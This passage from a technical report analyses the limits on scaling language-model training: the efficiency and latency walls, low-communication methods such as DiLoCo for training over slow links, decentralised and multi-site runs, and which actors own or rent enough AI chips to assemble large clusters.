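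*Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes DeepSeek's low total partly to better methods, and mentions doubts about whether the numbers are reliable. The average speed per chip makes them look plausible. DeepSeek matched Meta's speed, which was not extraordinary because it did most of its matrix arithmetic in 8 bits, which the chip can do twice as fast. Meta used 11.6 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek and 11.5 times as much compute, so DeepSeek saved chip-hours by needing less compute. Its model used fewer parameters per token, and its engineers kept the slower links from cancelling out that advantage.

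DeepSeek's run shows that a skilled developer can work around NVLink being slowed to about a third of its normal speed. This restriction would not have stopped Meta either. For the dense example, tensor parallelism at 160 GB/s would add about a second to every 6.2 seconds of work, making the run about 15% longer. DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence that developers can work around slow networks between servers. At 50 GB/s, its exchanges already took as long as the arithmetic. At half that speed, they would have taken twice as long and could no longer have fully overlapped with the arithmetic.

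A cluster estimate also applies only to a particular model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash outperformed V3.2 on most evaluations despite having far fewer total and active parameters. A rival might therefore match a model's abilities with far fewer chips than the original run used.

### Large sparse models in 2026

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that its developers trained on 2,048 B300 GPUs. They kept expert parallelism inside each server, as in step 1 of the procedure. To handle failures, they kept spare servers ready, sped up restarts and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes. Because the hardware was new, the engineers also had to search through daily software builds to find one that worked. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, a cluster of this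 size could train the sparse example in about 65 days.

A cluster that can hold a large model may still be too slow to train it in useful time. *Piper* (2026) describes a training system for scientific supercomputers and reports a test with a 1.7-trillion-parameter sparse model on 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU achieved only 33 trillion FLOP per second, less than a tenth of the speed in Meta's or DeepSeek's run. At that rate, the same GPUs would need more than eight years for the sparse example. The system kept 73% of its speed per GPU when the test grew from 64 GPUs to 1,024, so most of the shortfall was already present at 64 GPUs.

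### Where adding chips becomes inefficient

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a simulator to find out how far this way of training can scale. For a given amount of compute, the simulator calculates a plausible model shape and batch size, tests every way of dividing the work, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They count scaling as efficient if utilisation stays above 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

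If developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, doubling a model's parameters also doubles its training text and quadruples the compute. Finishing in the same time then takes four times as many chips. But if the batch stays the same size, each step contains only twice as much arithmetic, so each chip gets half as much work per step. As models keep growing, each chip's share eventually becomes so small that moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

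| Hardware | Limit for dense models, FLOP | Limit for sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The H100's limit is lower than the older A100's because its arithmetic speed rose more than the speed of its memory and links. A developer could exceed these efficiency limits by paying for more chips that sit idle more of the time.

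The simulator is optimistic in some ways. It ignores chip failures and assumes that every token goes to a single expert. Current sparse models often send each token to eight or more experts, which creates much more traffic, so the simulator's limits for sparse models are probably too high.

### The latency wall

Latency sets a second limit that extra chips can't overcome, because every matrix multiplication and every exchange between chips takes some minimum time, however many chips share the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and assume 9 microseconds once communication is included.

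Their simplified model has 100 layers with two multiplications each, first forward and then backward. One training step therefore takes at least:

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

At that rate, 90 days would allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the run could process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model would have 430 trillion parameters. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI uses 120 layers instead and gets 400 trillion parameters and the same rounded compute. Utilisation would start to fall earlier, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because an efficient pipeline needs steps longer than the minimum.

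Current runs are nowhere near this wall. A step in Meta's run took about 6 seconds, more than 1,500 times the minimum.

The wall is a limit on the number of training steps and therefore, for a given batch size, on the amount of text. A developer who trains a smaller model on more text reaches it with less compute. With Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of about 39 tokens per parameter, the wall would be at 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10³¹. Larger batches raise the limit, and have a stronger effect, because the limit grows with the square of the batch size. With Meta's batch of 16 million tokens and 126 layers, and the original ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the wall would be at about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

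### What newer hardware and larger batches change

Newer racks raise the efficiency limit, but it is hard to say how far. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula gives about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for racks of 72 GPUs, each with 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and an 800 Gbit/s network port, but latency would start to reduce utilisation before that. In their full simulation, connecting every H100 by NVLink raised the limit for dense models only to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A 72-GPU rack extends NVLink much less than that, so a limit between 2 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP seems more realistic if batches grow as slowly as the simulation assumes.

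The critical batch size may well grow faster than the sixth root of training compute, the rate the baseline assumes. Zhang and colleagues measured it growing roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, which implies something closer to the fourth root of compute. According to Epoch AI, using this scaling law in the full model moves the start of the fall in utilisation from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* describes square-root growth as the standard finding and as consistent with its own measurements.

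The higher limit therefore looks better supported than the baseline, though it depends on extrapolating a long way from small models. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* proposes a scaling law that treats batch size and the number of steps separately and needs far fewer test runs to fit, which could make checks at larger scales practical. An even faster growth rate, from earlier work at DeepSeek, would raise the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic.

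If compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, the largest runs will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. A 90-day run of that size would need about 3.3 million of the chips used in the examples. Money could become the tighter limit soon afterwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100.

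Developers with slower networks would reach the efficiency limit in much smaller training runs. In the simplified formula, the limit varies with the fourth power of the network's speed, so halving the speed between H100 servers cuts the limit by a factor of 16, to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is still more than twice the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

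## Testing whether training can run over slow links

Over a home internet connection, ordinary data parallelism would take thousands of years to train a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the calculation for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. In an all-reduce, each participant sends about two numbers per parameter, so:

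Time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per number ÷ link speed

With 32-bit numbers, one exchange takes about 8 days. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes 235,000 steps, each with its own exchange, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. To fit them into 100 days, developers would have to cut the traffic nearly 20,000-fold. They can make up much of the difference by exchanging results less often, sending less each time and keeping the chips working during each exchange.

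### Training alone for many steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method that many later runs have adopted. Each site holds a full copy of the model, and the sites repeat a cycle:

1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for a set number of steps, using the fast links between its own chips.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes over the slow links.
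4. A second optimiser applies the average change to the shared weights, together with part of the changes from earlier rounds.

If each site trains alone for 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold. In the main test, eight sites used DiLoCo to train a model of 150 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of text and arithmetic reached 15.30. This comparison slightly favors DiLoCo, because ordinary training reached 14.72 when the same arithmetic was spread over eight times as many steps with smaller batches, though such a run would take eight times as long.

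Longer gaps between exchanges make the model somewhat worse. In the same experiments, exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift further apart between exchanges, so their average change is less like the update that ordinary training would make.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 10 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps. The table compares the resulting prediction error with that of ordinary training.

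| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as models get larger, but it may not disappear as quickly as results from smaller models suggest. Charles and colleagues fitted curves to models of up to 2.4 billion parameters and projected from them that training with four copies would overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion. At 10 billion, it was still 0.3% behind.

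Even a 1% difference is expensive, because prediction error falls very slowly as models grow. The paper also fits a single law to all its results:

Prediction error ∝ parameters^(−0.0985) × copies^(0.0116)

By this law, going from one copy to eight raises the error by 2.4%. To offset this, a developer would need about 1.28 times as many parameters and, if the amount of training text grew in proportion, 1.6 times as much compute. Epoch AI interprets the same results as equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in compute. Both compute figures use a single DiLoCo copy as the baseline, which did slightly better than ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, eight copies needed only about a quarter more compute.

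If every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, then 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as one. That is a long extrapolation from eight copies, but other evidence also suggests that training with very many copies is inefficient. When Douillard and colleagues went from 16 copies of their small model to 64, they used four times as much compute and perplexity barely changed.

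### Sending smaller updates

Sites can also send fewer bits by rounding each number to a shorter format, which is called quantisation. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic eightfold. Google researchers tested quantisation on a model of 2 billion parameters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Using 4 bits instead of 16 raised the prediction error by only 0.09%, although the average score on image tasks fell from 36.6 to 34.4. Using 2 bits raised the error by 32%, and using a single bit raised it by 83%.

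Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined it with quantisation in a method called SparseLoCo. Each participant, or peer, divides its update into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each chunk. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so:

Compression = (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

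The peers exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full set of 32-bit numbers at every step.

SparseLoCo worked with 2-bit values even though Google's 2-bit test failed badly. Error feedback is a likely reason. Each peer keeps a record of the changes it hasn't sent and adds most of that record to its next update. If a weight keeps moving slightly in the same direction, its unsent changes add up until their total is among the 64 largest and gets sent.

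In SparseLoCo, each peer downloads the updates of all the others, so its traffic grows with the size of the network, unlike in an all-reduce. *SPICE* (2026) proposes that each peer exchange sparse updates with only a few others, newly chosen each round, and compares the traffic for 16 copies of the model. A network of thousands of peers would probably need a method like this.

### Sending while the chips work

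DiLoCo reduces the average traffic but not the peak. The link is idle for many steps, and then every site has to send its whole update while its chips wait. In INTELLECT-1, a run over the internet by the start-up Prime Intellect, the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then stopped for 7 or 8 to exchange updates.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps later. Google's 2026 system uses 24 fragments and sends one at every step, allowing two steps for each exchange. Google reports that such short delays hardly affect quality. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo with streaming and 4-bit updates needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

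The Google paper also simulates the bandwidth that eight data centres would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. Ordinary data parallelism needs 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The new system needs 3.3 Gbit/s with 16-bit updates and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit ones.

Exchanging data less often also reduces the bandwidth that larger models need. Charles and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B and estimated that ordinary data parallelism would need about 127 Gbit/s for the chips to spend half their time computing. With an exchange every 300 steps, 0.7 Gbit/s would be enough. For DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model that sends more gradient data for the same amount of computation, the figures were 324 and 1.7 Gbit/s.

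### Why memory at each site still limits the model

None of these methods reduces the memory a site needs for its full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, every site would need at least 34 B200s for the dense example and 84 for the sparse one. The site with the least memory therefore limits the size of the model, however many sites take part.

Covenant-72B came close to this limit. Its developers expected each peer to have at least eight B200s, which together have about 1.5 TB of memory. By the standard count, the model's 72.7 billion parameters take up 1.16 TB. If the error-feedback record uses 32-bit numbers, it adds another 0.29 TB, leaving almost nothing for activations. The peers therefore kept the record in ordinary memory while training, and swapped it with the optimiser state when exchanging updates. Even if activations took up no memory, eight B200s could hold only about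 96 billion parameters.

### Pipelines over the internet

Pipeline parallelism gets around the memory limit, but the sites then have to exchange data for every token. SWARM, a method Epoch AI describes, relies on what its inventors call the square-cube law. If a model becomes twice as wide, each token's activations contain twice as many numbers, but each layer's matrices contain four times as many, so the arithmetic quadruples. The time available to send each number therefore doubles.

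One layer of the dense example needs about 19 billion FLOP per token, which takes an H100 about 48 microseconds at the speed Meta achieved. In that time, the chip must send 16,384 16-bit numbers forwards and as many backwards, which requires about 11 Gbit/s. A model half as wide would need 22 Gbit/s. Both rates are far beyond a home connection, but slower chips need proportionally less bandwidth because they take longer to process each token.

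Compression narrows the gap much further. Pluralis Research, a start-up, designed models whose activations can be represented with far fewer numbers, which cuts traffic by up to 100 times. With a 100-fold cut, the dense example would need only about 110 Mbit/s per H100. Pluralis has used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a public run with 7.5 billion. It's unclear how well such restricted activations would work in a model fifty times larger. Compression also doesn't stop long delays between sites from lengthening the pipeline bubble.

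### What the runs have achieved

The table lists four runs over slow links, with compute estimated by the usual rule. The figures for Google's run are based on an assumed 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, FLOP | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Internet, up to 14 sites with 112 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Internet, approved participants |
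| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Internet, up to 20 contributing peers at a time, at least 8 B200s each |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 0.24 trillion (assumed) | 2 × 10²² (assumed) | One company, four US regions, 2–5 Gbit/s |

Covenant-72B spent a much smaller share of its time on communication than INTELLECT-1, although its model was seven times as large. Lidin and colleagues report that every 20 minutes of training needed 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1.

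The 70 seconds doesn't fit the stated connection speeds of 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. Each compressed update is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbit/s would take 10 minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes per second, eight times faster. At the stated speeds, the chips would still have spent about 60% of their time computing. The method would work either way, but the run may be weaker evidence about ordinary internet connections than it appears.

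The finished model is respectable for its compute. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, both trained in conventional clusters. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 had nearly twice as much training text, but it dates from 2023, and training methods and data have improved so much since then that a conventional run in 2026 should easily beat Llama 2 with the same compute. The comparison shows that the method produces a working model at this scale, but it doesn't rule out a loss in performance from slow links.

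Epoch AI offers a fairer comparison for INTELLECT-1, which scored about the same on Epoch's index of model capabilities as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained conventionally around the same time with similar compute. The first Consilience checkpoint did less well, scoring 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would score on a test with four possible answers per question.

### One company with several large sites

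A company that owns all the sites can lay its own fibre and may not need low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* tests this with a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster of 3.7 million GPUs, spread over 23 sites next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and linked by 4,800 km of fibre. At 30% utilisation, the cluster could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

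The example model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step takes about 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by at most 5%, Epoch AI allows the sites about a quarter of a second per step to exchange gradients. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Links of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second could send the 72 trillion 16-bit gradient values in 0.19 seconds, so the whole exchange would take about 0.22 seconds.

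Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost only about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres without the GPUs and another $150 billion for the racks.

The estimate depends on the batch size. The critical-batch law used earlier for the dense example gives a batch of about 360 million tokens, a third of Epoch AI's figure. Steps would then take about 1.5 seconds, and the exchange would add 14% to the run time instead of 5%. The company could build faster links, since they are a small part of the cost, or switch to low-communication methods. If those methods cut traffic a hundredfold, the run would need only 60 terabits per second, less than a third of MAREA's capacity.

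Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. The main reason to use several sites is that utilities can supply a few hundred megawatts in one place much more easily than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power. Linking many sites adds points of failure and complicates the software, and each site needs its own permits. A future training method might also need more communication than the links between sites could carry.

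Hardware failures give large companies another reason to make groups of chips less dependent on each other. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, each group trains without waiting for the others, and a central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight separate groups, the cluster did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures. With ordinary training, it did 58%, even using software that removes broken parts of the cluster and continues training.

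*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives 27% for conventional training, but that figure is for a system without such software. In tests on real hardware, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The paper also reports that the 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. It calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth. The run better supports the claim that 2–5 Gbit/s is enough for a model of this size.

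### Many small owners pooling their chips

Small owners can't lay their own fibre, and they also have to find enough chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training frontier models over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that decentralised projects were unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. The largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

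The technical part of this judgement rests partly on an extrapolation from INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit numbers and sparse updates would allow a model eight times as large, with 64 times the compute, over the same connections. Streaming would quadruple the compute again, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of the dense example's compute.

That total is probably too high. A larger model needs a larger cluster to finish on time, and a larger cluster spends less time computing between exchanges. Epoch AI accounts for this when it estimates the gain from streaming, but not when it estimates the gain from smaller updates. Applying the same correction to both gives about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still ten times the compute of Covenant-72B, and developers could raise this limit by exchanging less often or compressing more.

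Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on comparisons with other pools of computing hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The world also had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. Many of these may be idle at times, but a decentralised project could reach only a fraction of them.

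The 2026 results support the technical half of the judgement. Covenant-72B is much larger than INTELLECT-1, and its peers spent less time waiting. But the results give no sign that decentralised runs are catching up with the frontier. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and the two technical reports came out 15 months apart, which implies growth of only about fivefold a year. Frontier compute is growing at the same rate, so decentralised runs would never catch up if this continued, though two runs are too few to establish a new trend. Covenant-72B still used only about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, which was more than half a year old by then.

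Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, was also probably slower than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put its throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than that of a frontier data centre. The batch size, number of peers and round length that Lidin and colleagues later published imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make the gap more than 4,000-fold. At that rate, the network would need about 17 years to train the dense example and more than 200 years to train Grok 4.

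Even at this scale, fewer peers took part than the developers had planned for, so they had to extend their training schedule. Since anyone could join, they also needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. A validator checked a sample of the updates to see whether each one improved the model's predictions, and payments rewarded useful contributions. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round but only 16.9 contributed to the model, so nearly a third of the submissions went unused.

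Epoch AI's conclusion therefore still looks right, at least for pre-training at the frontier. But decentralised projects can matter for regulation without reaching the frontier. Smaller runs produce more capable models as methods improve, and rules that rely on finding large data centres could miss a run spread over many small sites.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes most of the chips' time and needs very little communication between sites.

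A worker that only generates text needs just the model's weights, as in serving. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits, compared with 512 GB for training by the standard count. The worker can finish an attempt without exchanging anything with other workers, and then it sends back only text, which takes up about 4 MB per million tokens.

The main burden is sending the workers new weights, which takes about eight and a half minutes for 64 GB at 1 Gbit/s. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, workers don't have to wait for the new weights to arrive. Epoch AI explains that the workers often keep generating text with a version of the model that is two to five steps old.

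Generating the attempts takes more GPU-hours than the backward pass, although it needs only half the arithmetic. The model writes one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each one, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. The company started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and coordinated the output of more than 800 machines. It discarded groups of attempts that all did equally well, because the model could not learn from them. The workers therefore had to generate more text for each training step, and they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

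A cap on links between chips would slow developers down less as they devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning. They would still need a pre-trained model to start from, and the machines that update it would still need fast links to each other. Decentralisation also has drawbacks that a company with its own cluster can avoid. Prime Intellect itself used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning run.

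## Judging which actors can assemble the cluster

A 90-day run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 186,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. At that utilisation, one H100 contributes about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, which gives a quick test for any actor:

Largest 90-day run, in FLOP ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ × H100-equivalents in one cluster

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and links, so the formula gives an upper limit that an actor with poor links or little memory wouldn't reach.

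### Who owns the chips

The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI put the largest single site in mid-2025 at 300,000, which is under 2% of that total. Its later *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, but that perhaps 16 million were running, because new chips take around three months to enter service.

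The largest sites have since grown faster than the total. By late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it had reached about 46 million H100-equivalents by late November, with some 37 million running. Colossus 2 would have held 3–4% of the total, and the five largest sites together would have held 10–13%.

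Ownership by company is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of those came from Google's own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

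Estimates of China's share of AI computing power range from 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up, and attributes about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million sold.

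*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the United States' share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at about 15% as of March 2025. Its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, so a single new entry can shift these shares noticeably. Companies' share rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, a change too large for a single new entry to explain.

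### Renting instead of owning

An actor can train on chips it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, yet they were among the three largest users in December 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from cloud companies |
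| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own sites |

Cloud companies can build whole sites to rent to their largest customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built for Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by January 2026. SpaceXAI now also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

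Renting a cluster for a single training run costs much less than building one. At 35% utilisation, training the dense example in 90 days takes about 14,100 H100s, or 30.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $107 million at the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour. Building the same capacity would cost about $410 million, based on estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* added 100,800 B300s, 197 megawatts of power and $7.5 billion in cost to the estimates for that site. That is about $74,000 per chip, or $29,000 per H100-equivalent.

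The rented chips still have to be close together, on a fast network, and available for months at a time. If a tenant rented a few chips from each of many providers, the links between them would be as slow as those in a volunteer network.

Chinese companies also rent on a large scale. ChinaTalk estimates that they can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, with a 90% range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. This is the largest and least certain part of its total. ChinaTalk doubts that this capacity is useful for large training runs, because of the delay between China and the data centres. That reason seems mistaken, because the chips in a run exchange data with each other, and engineers far away only send instructions and collect the results. A better reason for doubt is that this capacity is spread over many sites.

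### What can hold up a cluster

Few buyers can simply order a cluster and have it delivered, because several industries supply its parts and any of them can run short. HBM is the scarcest part now, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia has the largest allocation, which Epoch AI models as 52% of world output in 2026. Yet it is cutting the memory specification of next year's flagship GPU because of rising costs and limited supply.

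Memory is also the most expensive component. Epoch AI tracks what chip designers spend on high-bandwidth memory, advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs that become processors) and packaging. Memory accounted for 63% of this spending in the last quarter of 2025, according to a report by Digital Today. The wider of two uncertainty estimates is 54–73%.

A chip sells for far more than these parts cost. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte as a very conservative price for HBM. At that price, the 288 GB on a B300 would cost about $4,300, a ninth of the chip's roughly $40,000 price. The 6.48 TB that the dense example needs would cost less than $100,000. Even at several times that price, memory would be a small part of the budget for a large run. The shortage affects developers mostly by limiting how many chips anyone can make.

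The next step is packaging, which places the logic and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC assembles most leading chips this way, with a process called CoWoS. In 2026 packages are 5.5 times the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once, and they are planned to reach 14 times that area in 2028. A larger package holds more logic and memory, so each assembly failure wastes more of both.

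Switches and optics matter more as scale-up domains grow. Copper cables are enough inside a rack, but fast links between racks need optical modules, which use more power and fail more often. Nvidia's planned 576-GPU system will combine copper and optics, and recent reports suggest it has been delayed to 2028.

A cluster needs its power delivered to the site where its chips are. Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

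Money limits small actors but, so far, is only a weak limit for the leaders. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In June, the capital spending of the five big cloud and internet companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Buyers with money still have to wait for hardware. Nvidia reported an expected order backlog of $500 billion for 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Nvidia's chief executive later said the backlog had grown.

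A cluster is of little use without engineers who can keep a large training run going. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help. Epoch AI reports that they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### Huawei's chips and their memory

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. It made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Chinese makers together delivered about 1.65 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, half the speed of an H100, which began shipping in 2022.

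The company's plans for 2026 depend heavily on finding memory. This is Epoch AI's central estimate of what the company will make and where its memory will come from.

| Chip | Memory size and speed | Likely source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from China's CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
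| Ascend 950DT | 96 GB, 4 TB/s | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 96 GB, 4 TB/s | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips will provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Only 16% of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and half use no HBM at all. The stockpile of foreign HBM, which once held more than 10 million stacks, should run out during 2026.

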